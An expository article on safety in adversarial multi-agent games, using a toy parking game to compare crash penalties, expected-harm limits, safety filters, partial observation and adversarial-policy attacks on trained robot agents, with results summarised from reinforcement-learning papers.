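The crash rate also depends on the blocker, even when the average payoff doesn't. With halved penalties, the parker's best gamble averages 187.5 whichever spot the blocker guards. The cars crash 37.5% of the time if the blocker always guards the near spot and 62.5% of the time if it always guards the far one. An average of 187.5 does limit the crash rate, but only to 62.5%, because the parker gets at most 1,000 for parking and loses at least 300 in a crash.

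Engineers who train neural networks have a similar problem. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example. The task is to minimize cos(*x*), for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(*x*) below a limit. If we replace the limit with a penalty *c* and minimize cos(*x*) + *c* × sin(*x*), every *c* below 1 gives *x* = π/2, where sin(*x*) is as large as it can be and exceeds the limit. Every *c* above 1 gives *x* = 0, where sin(*x*) is far below the limit but cos(*x*) is as large as it can be. No penalty gives the right answer, where sin(*x*) exactly equals the limit.

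Even where a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take many training runs. In another example from Ramirez and colleagues, a search over penalties takes seven full runs to produce a network with half its parameters removed. They accept penalties for mild preferences, where no particular level matters. But designers usually have a target crash rate in mind, and a penalty is a poor way to reach it.

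### Later crashes count for less

The penalty also shrinks the later a crash happens. At the parking game's discount factor of 0.6, a crash five steps away counts as about 78 instead of 1,000, and a crash ten steps away counts as 6. A real crash does the same damage whether it happens now or five steps later. The discounting would make sense if the game were likely to stop before the crash, as in Shapley's model, but a car park doesn't stop operating after a few moves.

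Arriving after *j* + 1 moves instead of *j* lowers the parker's total by 1,000 × 0.6^*j*, which is also the penalty for a crash after *j* moves. The parker will therefore sometimes crash on purpose to save time. In the earlier example, the parker crashes after one move, parks after two and gets 300 in total. A safe detour of four moves is worth 324, so the parker should choose it over this shortcut. A detour of five moves is worth only 194, so the parker should crash instead.

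Making the parker more patient can make it crash. At a discount factor of 0.9, the shortcut is worth 7,200 and the four-move detour 6,561, so the parker crashes where it previously went around. The added patience raises the crash penalty from 600 to 900, but it raises the value of the two steps of parking lost to the detour from 576 to 1,539.

A designer who cares about crashes should therefore count harm separately from the rewards and not discount it. Programs that learn to stay safe often use a discount factor because it helps the calculation converge, but they can give it a different meaning. In *MAGICS* (2024), a method for training robot safety controllers, a factor of 0.99 means a 1% chance at each step that the episode ends immediately in a loss of safety. As the factor approaches 1, the calculation approaches the undiscounted worst case. In the parking game, by contrast, an early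 end cancels any crash still to come.

### Limiting expected harm

The designers can set a limit on the crash rate instead of guessing at a penalty. Suppose that in the two-spot game with halved penalties they allow a crash rate of at most 5%, whichever spot the blocker guards. The parker then can't go to either spot more than 5% of the time, because the blocker may be guarding it. Its best strategy is to go to the far spot 5% of the time, go to the near spot 3% of the time and wait the other 92%. This guarantees an average payoff of 15, compared with 187.5 without the limit. That loss is large, but everyone can see it, and the crash rate stays within 5% even if somebody later changes the rewards.

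Larger games need an algorithm that can find such a strategy. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies zero-sum games in which the players must together keep their expected harm per episode below a shared limit. In a *constrained equilibrium*, neither player can improve its payoff by changing only its own strategy, unless it breaks the limit. The players don't know at first where their actions will take them, so they have to learn while they play.

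The algorithm penalizes harm and adjusts the penalty in every episode. It first shifts each player's strategy to increase that player's payoff minus the current penalty weight times that player's harm. If total harm exceeds the limit, it then adds the excess to the weight. If total harm is below the limit, it lowers the weight, though never below 0. Finally, the players play the episode, and the algorithm uses what happened to improve its estimates of where actions lead.

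Ding and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total excess harm over *T* episodes grows no faster than about the square root of *T*. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the total grows about tenfold, so the bound on the average excess per episode falls to about a tenth. This guarantee applies only to the long run, so early episodes can go well over the limit, and cautious episodes can offset dangerous ones.

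The theorem doesn't apply to the parking game as it stands. Harm in the theorem is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's own position and action, but a crash depends on where both cars are. The theorem also assumes that both players will give up some of their payoff to stay within the limit, whereas the blocker in the parking game wants to crash.

A limit of zero also makes training unstable, as *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) explains. Harm is never negative, so it can never fall below the limit, and the penalty weight can only rise. As the weight grows, so do the adjustments to the strategy. The paper's method, for teams of cooperating robots, avoids multiplying anything by a growing weight. It sets an upper bound on the task objective, which the robots try to minimize, and looks for the lowest bound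 that a safe strategy can meet.

Even a parker that meets its limit may occasionally have a severe crash, because the limit applies only to the average. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *Turning Safety into Competence* that the average depends on the opponent. A robot can stay within its limit against every opponent it trained with but still exceed it against a new one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter rule that better suits a hostile blocker. Only the protagonist has to stay safe, but it must do so at every step, whatever the adversary does. The program learns one policy for the task and another purely for safety. Wherever safety is still possible, the task policy may choose only actions that preserve it. If the adversary can already force a violation, the task policy copies the safety policy to try to minimize the violation.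 In benchmark tests, the protagonist stayed safe both without an adversary and against adversaries that attacked its safety or its performance.

### Overriding dangerous moves

A *safety filter* applies the same strict rule from outside. It is a program that checks each move the parker proposes and replaces the dangerous ones, so the parker's ordinary strategy can concentrate on parking. A simple filter works as follows:

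1. Before play, a computer assigns each position a safety value. This is the reach-avoid value without a target to reach and with the sign reversed, so a negative value means that the blocker can force a crash.
2. During play, the parker's ordinary strategy proposes a move.
3. The filter considers every reply the blocker could make. If the resulting position is safe in every case, the move goes ahead unchanged.
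4. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a move from a *fallback strategy*, which is the one that does best at staying clear.

In the position from the start of this section, the filter would reject both moves toward the spot, because the blocker has a reply to each that causes a crash. It would allow the parker to retreat if the parker could keep avoiding a crash from its new position. A parker that starts in a safe position and has a perfect filter never crashes, whatever the blocker does. The filter rejects an unsafe move even if the parker would play it only some of the time, because it allows no chance of a crash.

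As the number of variables grows, exact safety values take too much computation, so engineers train neural networks to approximate them. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains a controller against simulated disturbances chosen to make it fail. This training doesn't guarantee safety, so the paper's most careful filter checks the learned fallback before relying on it. The filter simulates the fallback from the position the proposed action would lead to, calculates how far any disturbance could push the vehicle off that path, and allows the action only if the whole surrounding region is free of collisions. The paper reports that this filter was safe in every test on a car with five state variables, while filters that relied on the learned value or a single simulated game occasionally failed.

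Simulating a single game takes much less computation, though, and can handle more complicated machines. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety filter for four-legged robots whose motion takes 36 variables to describe. Before each action, the filter simulates a game between the robot's fallback and a learned adversary, and it blocks the action if the robot would lose. In tests on two kinds of physical robot, with people tugging at them and on terrain missing from the model, the filter worked better than the alternatives.

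Wu and colleagues study the game most like the parking game. Two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Their method, S2C, first trains a filter against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the robot to win with the filter on, and keeps the same filter for the actual games.

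In simulation, the S2C robot won 76.5% of its games and committed no safety violation in 90.0% of them. Two methods that limit expected harm were safe in only 65% and 69% of games. In trials against a human opponent, the S2C robot was safe in eight of ten games attacking a line and nine of ten defending it. One of the harm-limiting methods committed a violation in all ten attacks. It was safe in all ten defences, but only because it wandered across the field without challenging the human.

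The filter clearly reduced violations, but they still occurred in one in ten games. Learned filters are approximations, and Wu and colleagues leave open how much the filters' errors could matter in a competitive game.

Their rules also discourage ramming, which is how the blocker wins the parking game. When the robots collide, the one closing faster on the other is at fault and loses. Wu and colleagues prove that if both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when both sides keep to safe strategies. A perfect filter would still protect the parker from a reckless blocker, but the theorem wouldn't cover that contest.

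### Do filters make agents too cautious?

Filters, like any design that assumes a hostile blocker, have the drawback that there usually isn't one. In the two-spot game, the blocker might be guarding either spot, so a filter would never let the parker go to one, even if the other driver weren't trying to block. Nguyen and colleagues similarly complain that earlier filters for walking robots, which relied on simplified models of the robots' motion, restricted agility too much and could still fail to prevent accidents.

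A filter that always intervened would be perfectly safe but useless, so a collision rate alone isn't enough to judge one. *ConDR* (2026) therefore reports both the collision rate and how often the filter took over in its tests of learned filters on simulated aircraft, some of them with a pursuer.

One defence of assuming the worst of every other agent is that the assumption should matter only when danger is near. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) acknowledges that this assumption may look too conservative, but when the cars are far apart, even the blocker's worst move can't cause a crash soon, so the filter shouldn't need to interfere. This defence is good for a mostly empty car park but weaker for a small lot with a blocker beside the only free spot. The assumption also lets an agent check its own safety without knowing what the others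 are about to do.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reply for a single agent. A perfect filter changes only actions that could lead to failure, so every strategy that never fails is still available. The paper proves that an agent that learns the best strategy with the filter on does as well as the best strategy that never fails. In simulated tasks from a standard benchmark, the filtered agents had no violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered agents.

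The proof compares the filtered agent only with other agents that never fail. In the two-spot game with halved penalties, the best strategy that never crashes is to wait, which earns 0, while gambling earns 187.5. The filter doesn't reduce the payoff below that of the best completely safe strategy, but that strategy already gives up everything the parker could have gained. Where there is no safe way in, the designers must either give up the space or accept a stated risk, which only a limit on expected harm allows.

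The theorem also assumes that the agent learns with the filter on. Wu and colleagues tried adding their filter to robots that had already trained without one. The share of safe games rose by up to 22 percentage points, but win rates changed by no more than about 7 points in either direction. Those robots kept proposing dangerous moves, and the filter kept interrupting them. Some of the caution that people blame on filters may therefore come from adding them only after training.

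Another way to reduce caution is to narrow down what the other agent might do. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) describes a car approaching a person crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian, who moves along the road at up to 2 metres per second, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8. The car watches the person's movements and updates the probability of each type. When a type becomes unlikely enough, the filter stops preparing for the moves that only that type could make. It still assumes the worst of the remaining moves, so the car doesn't have to trust the person to cooperate.

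Hu ran 1,000 simulated trials against an opponent trained to cause failures. With this filter, the car stayed safe in 94.3% of them and finished its task in 99.8%. With a filter that ignored what the car had learned, it stayed safe in 77.7% and finished in only 37.6%. This more pessimistic filter was probably less safe because very few positions count as safe when the person might do almost anything, and a learned fallback often has to start from a position it can't recover from.

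The weakness of this approach is that the car may guess wrong. In 475 of the 20,000 trials in a larger test, the person made a move that the car had ruled out, and 338 of those trials (71%) ended in a safety violation. Only 100 of the other trials did (about 0.5%). The adversary had also learned to exploit the guessing by moving in ways that kept the car unsure which type it was facing, so the car was slow to learn what to prepare for.

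Hu's remedy is to predict at the start of each encounter whether the car's guesses will be reliable. If they won't be, the system hands control back to the driver or switches to a more conservative filter. For the remaining encounters, the safety rate Hu could certify rose from 97.3% to 99.2%. But these percentages apply only to the one adversary used in the test, and the car might be less safe against a cleverer one.

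## What if the cars cannot see everything?

In the parking game, cars count as crashed when the perception function puts them in the same grid cell, whether or not they collide. Cars at (1.01, 1.01) and (1.99, 1.99) are about 1.39 units apart, yet they count as crashed because both are in cell (2, 2). Cars in the same cell can be almost 1.41 units apart, the length of the cell's diagonal. Cars at (1.99, 1.5) and (2.01, 1.5) are only 0.02 units apart, but the parker loses nothing because they are in different cells.

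A proof that the parker never crashes would therefore apply only to the cars' percepts, and the vehicles themselves might still collide. Designers could prevent this by also counting a crash when the cars are in neighbouring cells, including diagonal neighbours, because cars in any other pair of cells are at least one unit apart. But a blocker in one of the four middle cells would then keep the parker out of nine of the 16 cells. Defining a crash by the cars' coordinates, for example when both coordinates differ by less than a car's width, would leave the parker more room. The boundaries would still be straight, so the algorithm could handle them, though it would probably need more regions.

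The problem is worse with a neural network, because its output determines both what the cars perceive and which positions count as crashes. If retraining shifted a border, some positions would no longer count as crashes even though the cars were no farther apart. A test in this game could never reveal a collision that the network failed to detect.

### Why strategies may use exact positions

The perception function doesn't limit what the two agents know, either. A strategy may depend on exact positions, as in the earlier example where the parker risked a crash from one quarter of a cell but not from another. A car that saw only cells could not apply such a strategy directly.

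*Strategy synthesis for zero-sum neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic games* assumes that both agents can observe the full state. Partial observation is easy to add to the model, since it only requires each agent to act the same way in situations it can't tell apart, but there were no general algorithms for computing values and strategies under that requirement. The paper treats solving the fully observed game as a step toward solving the harder one, because a game with hidden information can sometimes be converted into one without it by including the agents' beliefs in the state.

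### What a car can infer from cells

A *belief* gives the probability of each state the agent might be in. A parker that sees only cells, but remembers its own moves, can work out which quarter of its cell its car is in after one horizontal and one vertical move. Suppose it moves right. If its column changes, the car is now in the left half of the new column, and if not, it is in the right half of the old one. A vertical move locates the car in the top or bottom half in the same way. The fully observed game requires no more detail than this about the parker's own position.

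The blocker is harder to locate because the parker sees the blocker's cell but not its moves. Suppose the blocker moves only sideways and is equally likely to be in either half of its cell. The parker expects it to go right 90% of the time from the left half and left 30% of the time from the right half. In either half, going the other way would take it out of the cell.

After one move, the blocker is still in the same cell. Either it started in the left half and moved right, which had probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or it started in the right half and moved left, which had probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The parker divides 0.45 by the total of 0.60 and concludes that the blocker is now in the right half with probability 75%.

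That figure is only as reliable as the parker's assumption about the blocker's strategy, and a blocker that knows the assumption can exploit it. The parker's belief depends on the blocker's strategy, and the blocker's best strategy depends on that belief, so an algorithm has to solve for both together.

### What hiding is worth

The blocker does better when it knows where the parker is heading. Suppose the parker can use only one of two spots, each equally likely, and the blocker can guard one. The parker earns 1,000 for parking, loses 500 in a crash and gets 0 for staying out. If the blocker knows the right spot, it guards it, so the parker stays out and gets 0. If the blocker doesn't know, it guards the wrong spot half the time, so the parker can drive in and earn 250 on average.

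Over many steps, the parker's moves can reveal its target. Sometimes it can hide the target without lengthening its trip. If the two spots are at the top of the lot and the parker starts below the midpoint between them, it can make all its upward moves first and turn left or right only at the end.

Hiding what you know usually has a drawback, as in a game that Hexner proposed in 1979. *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2024) works through a version in which the target is at −1 or 1 on a line and only one player knows which. Each player chooses a point on the line at every moment. The informed player loses points for its own squared distance from the target, with weight *d*₁, and gains points for the other player's squared distance, with weight *d*₂. The weights may change over time.

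If both targets are equally likely, both players stay at 0 until a certain time and then go to the true target. While they wait, each is one unit from the target, so hiding the true target adds *d*₁ − *d*₂ per unit of time to the informed player's total cost. It should keep hiding as long as this lowers that total. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2025) describes the informed player in the first phase as acting as though it knew only the probabilities of the targets.

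### Games in which one player sees everything

Hidden information makes games much harder to solve. Even if the parker knew its own position exactly, its belief about the blocker would be a list of 64 probabilities, one for each small square. If each probability had to be a multiple of 10%, there would still be about 600 billion possible lists.

If both players have private information, the parker also needs beliefs about what the blocker believes, including what the blocker believes about the parker's beliefs, and so on. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) studies games of this kind, such as one between an attacker and a defender of a computer-controlled physical system. Some key problems are *undecidable* even for a single agent with partial observation, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. With infinitely many states, a two-player game may not have a value.

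*One-sided games* avoid endless beliefs about beliefs because one player sees the whole state and everything the other player observes, so it can work out the other's beliefs. In a one-sided parking game, the parker would see only percepts and the blocker would see everything. This would suit a cautious designer, because any outcome the parker can guarantee against an all-seeing blocker is also guaranteed against one that sees less.

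*Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) presented the first algorithm for discounted pursuit games in which the evader sees everything. A game's value depends on the pursuing units' positions and their belief about the evader, so the pursuer doesn't need to remember the whole history.

The value is also *convex* in the belief, which later algorithms use. Suppose an evader that can't move is in the first of two cells with probability *p*, and the pursuer may search one cell, earning 100 if the evader is there. Searching the first cell is worth 100*p* and searching the second is worth 100(1 − *p*). The value is the larger of the two, so it is 50 when *p* is one half and rises in a straight line to 100 as *p* goes to 0 or 1. In general, each plan's expected reward plotted against the belief is a straight line or flat surface, and the value at each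 belief is the highest of these.

### Closing in on the value from both sides

*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* extends these methods to continuous positions and neural perception. Value iteration still converges in theory, but the number of plans it must store can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper instead uses *heuristic search value iteration*, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value and focuses on beliefs that could arise from the starting belief.

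The algorithm computes the lower bound from a list of plans. For each plan, it stores the payoff the plan guarantees in each region of positions, then averages those payoffs, weighted by the belief. It computes the upper bound from a list of beliefs whose upper bounds it already has. Because the value is convex, the value of a belief halfway between two of these is at most the average of their upper bounds.

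The algorithm looks ahead through possible play from the starting belief. At each step, it follows the action and observation with the largest remaining gap between the bounds, weighted by their probability. It solves linear programs to tighten both bounds at the beliefs it visits. The paper proves that the gap at the starting belief eventually falls below any chosen tolerance. Both bounds are still correct if the program stops early.

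One test is a pursuit in a square three units on a side, divided into nine cells. The pursuer uses a neural network to estimate which cell it is in and never observes the evader, while the evader sees everything. Each step the two spend in the same cell earns the pursuer 100, and play continues after a capture. Captures here depend on the players' true cells, so errors in the network can make the pursuer miss captures.

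| Pursuers | Discount factor | Running time | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.7 | 15 minutes | 5.07 | 9.18 |
| One | 0.7 | 2 hours | 5.28 | 6.63 |
| One | 0.9 | 2 hours | 22.4 | 58.9 |
| Two | 0.7 | 2 hours | 14.1 | 39.9 |

A value between 5.28 and 6.63 is low, since at a discount factor of 0.7 a single certain capture after eight moves would be worth about 5.8. Adding a second pursuer helps a great deal. Even the lower bound for two pursuers is more than twice the upper bound for one. But with two pursuers there are 64 combinations of moves at each step, and two hours isn't enough to bring the bounds close together.

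A second, coarser network shows how an opponent can exploit bad perception. In one simulation, the pursuer repeatedly misidentifies its own cell. The rules forbid moves that would leave the square from the cell it thinks it occupies, so it explores less of the square. The evader moves to a corner that the pursuer won't visit and stays there. The pursuer never catches it, even when it thinks they are in almost exactly the same place.

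The paper describes the pursuer's performance with the coarse network as considerably worse. The published values can't show how much worse, because the bounds for the coarse network use a discount factor of 0.99 and those for the better network use 0.7 to 0.9.

### A vehicle and a pedestrian

The other test is closer to road safety. A vehicle approaches a crossing at up to 30 km/h and can speed up, slow down or keep its speed. A neural network trained on recorded pedestrian behaviour uses the pedestrian's last two positions to classify the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The vehicle sees only this classification and its own speed. The pedestrian acts as the hostile opponent, sees everything, and can move forward or back at 4.5 metres per second.

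This model defines a crash by actual distance. The vehicle loses 200 at each step in which the box around the pedestrian is within half a metre of it sideways and one metre ahead. A late or wrong classification can lead to a crash that the vehicle did not anticipate. The parking game does not include such crashes.

The vehicle found a safe strategy in many simulations. In others, the network recognised the pedestrian's intention much later, and the program could not find a strategy that was always safe from one of those starting points.

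The bounds are less reassuring than the successful simulations. The reported scores seem to be shifted so that a trip without a crash earns 666.67. After two hours, one case had an upper bound of 666.67 and a lower bound of 620.54. The starting positions were supposed to allow the vehicle to avoid a crash, but the guaranteed score is about 46 below that of a crash-free trip. One step of crashing five moves into the trip would lower the score by 200 × 0.7⁵, or about 34, so the guarantee doesn't rule out such a crash.

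The network's input is a pair of coordinates rather than a camera image, so the analysis does not cover errors in finding the pedestrian, for example in rain or glare.

### Working out moves during play

A complete strategy for such a game takes a lot of memory because it has to cover every belief that might arise. In *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2024) compute the bounds in advance but work out each move only when a player needs it. Each player solves one linear program per step.

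The pursuer's method adapts *continual resolving*, which an earlier program used to play poker. The pursuer carries forward its belief and a list of payoffs it can still guarantee, one for each position the evader might be in. At every step, it chooses move probabilities that preserve those guarantees. Otherwise, it could choose a move that looked just as good on average but abandoned a guarantee it was relying on.

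The pursuer updates its belief by assuming that the evader picks its moves uniformly at random. This assumption is usually false, but it gives every possible move a nonzero probability, so the pursuer never rules out the evader's true position. If the pursuer instead assumed a particular strategy, an unexpected move could eliminate every position from its belief. The guarantee doesn't depend on the evader moving randomly, because it holds separately for every position in the belief. But the belief can include many positions, which makes the linear programs larger.

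The evader sees the true state and keeps an estimate of what the pursuer believes. This estimate can be wrong, but the evader's guarantee from the starting belief still holds. However, the evader doesn't take full advantage of the pursuer's mistakes.

Yan and colleagues tested both methods on the pursuit game with a discount factor of 0.7. According to the bounds computed in advance, the pursuer can guarantee at least 5.07, and the evader can hold the pursuer to at most 6.07. As expected, the two players' beliefs sometimes differed. In one position, the pursuer still considered a location possible that was missing from the evader's estimate of the pursuer's belief.

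Neither of these papers solves the parking game with partial observation. A solution would show how much the parker gains from better sensors, by comparing the game's value when the parker sees only cells with its value when the parker sees everything.

### When information arrives late

A car may also see the other car's exact position, but only after a delay. In *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) study an attacker that tries to reach a target and a faster defender that tries to catch it by coming within a distance *r*. The defender knows its own current position but sees only where the attacker was a fixed time *τ* ago. Both players know the delay.

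Let *v*(A) and *v*(D) be the two top speeds, and let *d*(A) and *d*(D) be the players' starting distances from some point. Without a delay, the attacker can be sure of reaching the point if

*d*(A)/*v*(A) ≤ (*d*(D) − *r*)/*v*(D).

With the delay, the condition becomes

*d*(A)/*v*(A) ≤ (*d*(D) − *r*)/*v*(D) + *τ*.

Suppose the attacker has speed 0.5 and is 1 unit from a parking spot, while the defender has speed 1, a reach of 0.2 and is 2.1 units away. The defender can protect the spot because it needs 1.9 units of time to cover it and the attacker needs 2 to arrive. With a delay of 0.2, the defender needs 2.1 and the attacker gets in.

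The delay gives the attacker a head start. Zhao and colleagues assume that the defender stands still until its first information arrives, so the attacker moves freely for a time *τ*. The two then play an ordinary game from where they are. If both play their best, they drive straight toward the same point, and the later delays don't disadvantage the defender any further. The attacker can also predict where the defender will go during the next *τ*, because those movements depend on what the attacker has already done.

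The condition can also be written with the defender's reach reduced from *r* to *r* − *v*(D)*τ*. In the paper's main simulation, the defender's speed is 1, the attacker's is 0.5, and the reach and the delay are both 0.2, so the reduced reach is zero. The defender catches the attacker 1.337 units from the target. Without the delay, the first condition gives a distance of about 1.446.

The simulation also included simpler strategies. An attacker that always heads for the nearest point of the target does worse, getting no closer than 1.390. A defender that always chases the attacker's last known position lets the attacker get as close as 1.257.

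A defender that chases old positions can at best reach where the attacker was *τ* ago, up to *v*(A)*τ* behind where the attacker is now. The paper therefore assumes that *r* is larger than *v*(A)*τ*, since otherwise the chase might never end. With the numbers above, the delay *τ* must be less than 0.4.

A second defender can help even if its information is very late. In one example, a defender with a delay of 0.3 can alone keep the attacker 0.936 units from the target, and one with a delay of 0.9 can alone keep it 0.800 units away. Together they can keep it 0.945 units away, only slightly farther than the first defender can alone. Zhao and colleagues show that at most two defenders determine where a team catches a single attacker when both sides play optimally.

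A designer who wants to guarantee that a parker gets in should not rely on the blocker's delay, because a parker that overestimates the delay may drive within the blocker's reach. Ignoring the delay is dangerous when designing a guard, because the guard would then seem to protect places it can't reach in time.

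## How well do trained agents play against an opponent built to beat them?

A trained agent can win almost every game against the opponents it practiced against and still lose almost every game to one trained to beat it. The parker's strategies in earlier sections came from calculation, so their guarantees held against any blocker that followed the rules. An agent that learns by practice has such a guarantee only if its training has reached an equilibrium, and its record against its practice partners doesn't show whether it has.

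The right measure is *exploitability*, the amount the strongest possible opponent can gain over the value of the game. In the two-spot game, whose value is 0, a parker that always goes to the near spot has an exploitability of 1,000.

In larger games, nobody can compute the worst-case opponent exactly, so researchers freeze the agent's strategy and train an attacker against it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that freezing one side turns the game into an ordinary one-player learning problem. The attacker has the easier job because it doesn't need to randomise or guard against being exploited in turn. Its gain is only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, since a better attacker might gain more.

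### Learning by self-play

In self-play, an agent practises against copies of itself. If the two roles differ, as they do for a parker and a blocker, two separate policies train against each other. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) explain in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* that self-play is appealing because the opponent is always about as skilled as the learner. The game is therefore never hopeless or trivial, and it gets harder as both sides improve.

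This also makes progress hard to see. *MatrixWorld* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2023) compares such training to the arms race between predators and prey, in which predators may catch no more prey than before because both sides have improved. They note that an arms race can end in an equilibrium or go in cycles. A 50% win rate in self-play is compatible with either outcome.

How well an agent plays depends heavily on which opponents it practised against. Bansal and colleagues trained simulated humanoid sumo wrestlers in several ways and matched them against each other. Wrestlers that had practised only against the latest version of their opponent won 25% of their bouts, while those that had practised against random versions from the later half of the opponent's training won 63%. Agents trained for a long time against a single partner also adapted to its habits and did poorly against opponents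 from a separate training run.

### Littman's soccer players

In 1994, Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced *minimax-Q*, which aims to learn an equilibrium strategy without being told the rules of the game. Applied to parking, the program would keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*, *o*). Each is the parker's expected payoff if it takes action *a* in state *s*, the blocker takes action *o*, and both play optimally afterwards. The entries for one state form a matrix game, and the program finds its value *V*(*s*) by linear programming. When a pair of moves earns reward *r* and leads to state *s*′, the program changes the entry to

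(1 − *α*) × *Q*(*s*, *a*, *o*) + *α* × (*r* + *b* × *V*(*s*′)),

where *b* is the discount factor and *α* is a learning rate that shrinks over time. For example, suppose that an entry is 0 and the moves earn nothing but lead to a state worth 500. With a discount factor of 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.1, the entry rises to 0.1 × 0.6 × 500 = 30. With enough practice, the entries should approach those that value iteration would compute from the rules.

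Ordinary *Q-learning* treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment and leaves the opponent's action out of its table of values. The strategy it learns is deterministic because it picks the action with the highest value in each state.

Littman tested both methods on a soccer game with two players on a four-by-five grid. On each turn, the players simultaneously choose whether to step to a neighbouring square or stand still, and the computer carries out the two moves in random order. A player that tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player gets the ball. A defender that can predict the attacker's next step can block it forever, so an attacker must choose its moves partly at random to score against a good defender.

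Littman trained four players for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning. For each method, one player trained against an opponent that moved at random, and the other against a learner using the same method. All four then played a random opponent and a hand-built one with simple rules for scoring and blocking. Finally, Littman froze each player and used Q-learning to train a challenger against it. The table shows the share of completed games that each player won.

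| Training | Against random | Against hand-built | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random partner | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, learning partner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random partner | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, learning partner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The player with the best record against the two standard opponents never scored against its challenger. Littman found that it had learned, by luck, a defence that worked perfectly against the hand-built player. Anyone choosing a player by its results against the standard opponents would have picked one of the two most exploitable.

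The game is symmetric, so an optimal player would win about half its games against even the strongest challenger. The minimax-Q players won less often because they had not finished learning after a million steps.

### A runner and a blocker

Among games played by trained agents, the closest to the parking game is *You Shall Not Pass*, one of several contests that Bansal and colleagues built in a physics simulator. Two humanoid robots, each with 17 motorised joints, start face to face. The runner tries to cross a finish line on the far side, and the blocker tries to stop it.

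The runner gets 1,000 points for crossing the line and loses 1,000 if it fails. The blocker loses 1,000 if the runner crosses. A blocker that stops the runner gets 1,000 if it is standing at the end and 0 otherwise, so the game isn't exactly zero-sum. There is no penalty for colliding, unlike in the parking game. In self-play, the blocker learned to block with raised hands, and the runner eventually learned to duck.

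Gleave and colleagues froze the published runner robot, which had trained for at least 680 million steps, and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The blocker had no access to the inside of the runner's network. It was rewarded only at the end of each game, for winning, whether or not it was still standing.

A blocker trained to beat the runner won 86% of its games. It drops to the ground and lies in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The original blocker, which stands and tries to get in the way, won only 47% against the same runner.

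### Why lying down works

To find out how the attacker wins, Gleave and colleagues blindfolded the runner. They left its network unchanged but fixed its input for the blocker's position at a typical starting value. They also tried one blocker that moved at random and another that lay limp.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blindfolded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Original blocker | 47% | 78% |
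| Trained attacker | 86% | At most 1% |
| Random movements | Under 1% | Not reported |
| Limp body | Under 1% | Not reported |

Once the runner was blindfolded, the attacker rarely won, so it must have been winning because of how the runner reacted to seeing it, not by physical obstruction. But an unfamiliar sight isn't enough to make the runner fall, because the runner easily beat the random and limp blockers, which it had never met in training either.

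The activity inside the runner's network suggests the same. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to this activity during normal games, then used it to measure how typical the activity was when the runner faced other blockers. The attacker caused the least typical activity, but the random blocker caused activity that was almost as unusual. The attacker must therefore have found particular postures that cause the kind of unusual activity that makes the runner fall.

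The attacker needs a body with enough moving parts for this attack to work. Gleave and colleagues tested this by using the same attack on two types of sumo robot. Humanoid wrestlers see 24 numbers describing the opponent's joints, and four-legged "ants" see 15. The attack was much less successful with ants. Humanoid sumo wrestlers lose if they fall, so the attacker can't lie down. It learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead, and one opponent fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other opponents, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did.

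The blocker in the parking game controls only two coordinates, which leaves little room for such tricks. Against a real car that relies on cameras, a blocker would have much more room, because it could also vary its angle, its lights and anything else the network reacts to.

The blindfold result also shows that extra sensory input can make a trained agent play worse. In an exactly solved zero-sum game, extra information can never lower the value of the game for the player who receives it, because that player could ignore it. But a trained network doesn't reliably ignore information that hurts its play. Seeing its opponent helped the runner against the original blocker but badly hurt it against the attacker, so whether the sighted or the blindfolded runner is better depends on the opponent.

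### Does retraining help?

Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the attacker that beat it, and the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But the runner forgot how to play against the original blocker. Training it against both blockers reduced the forgetting, though the original blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before the retraining.

Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and trained new attackers against them. The new attackers won at least as often as the first attacker had before the retraining, but they had to change their method. They lay on the ground and tripped the runner, which required physical contact. The researchers take this change as a sign that retraining on a larger scale, against a varied and growing pool of opponents, might work.

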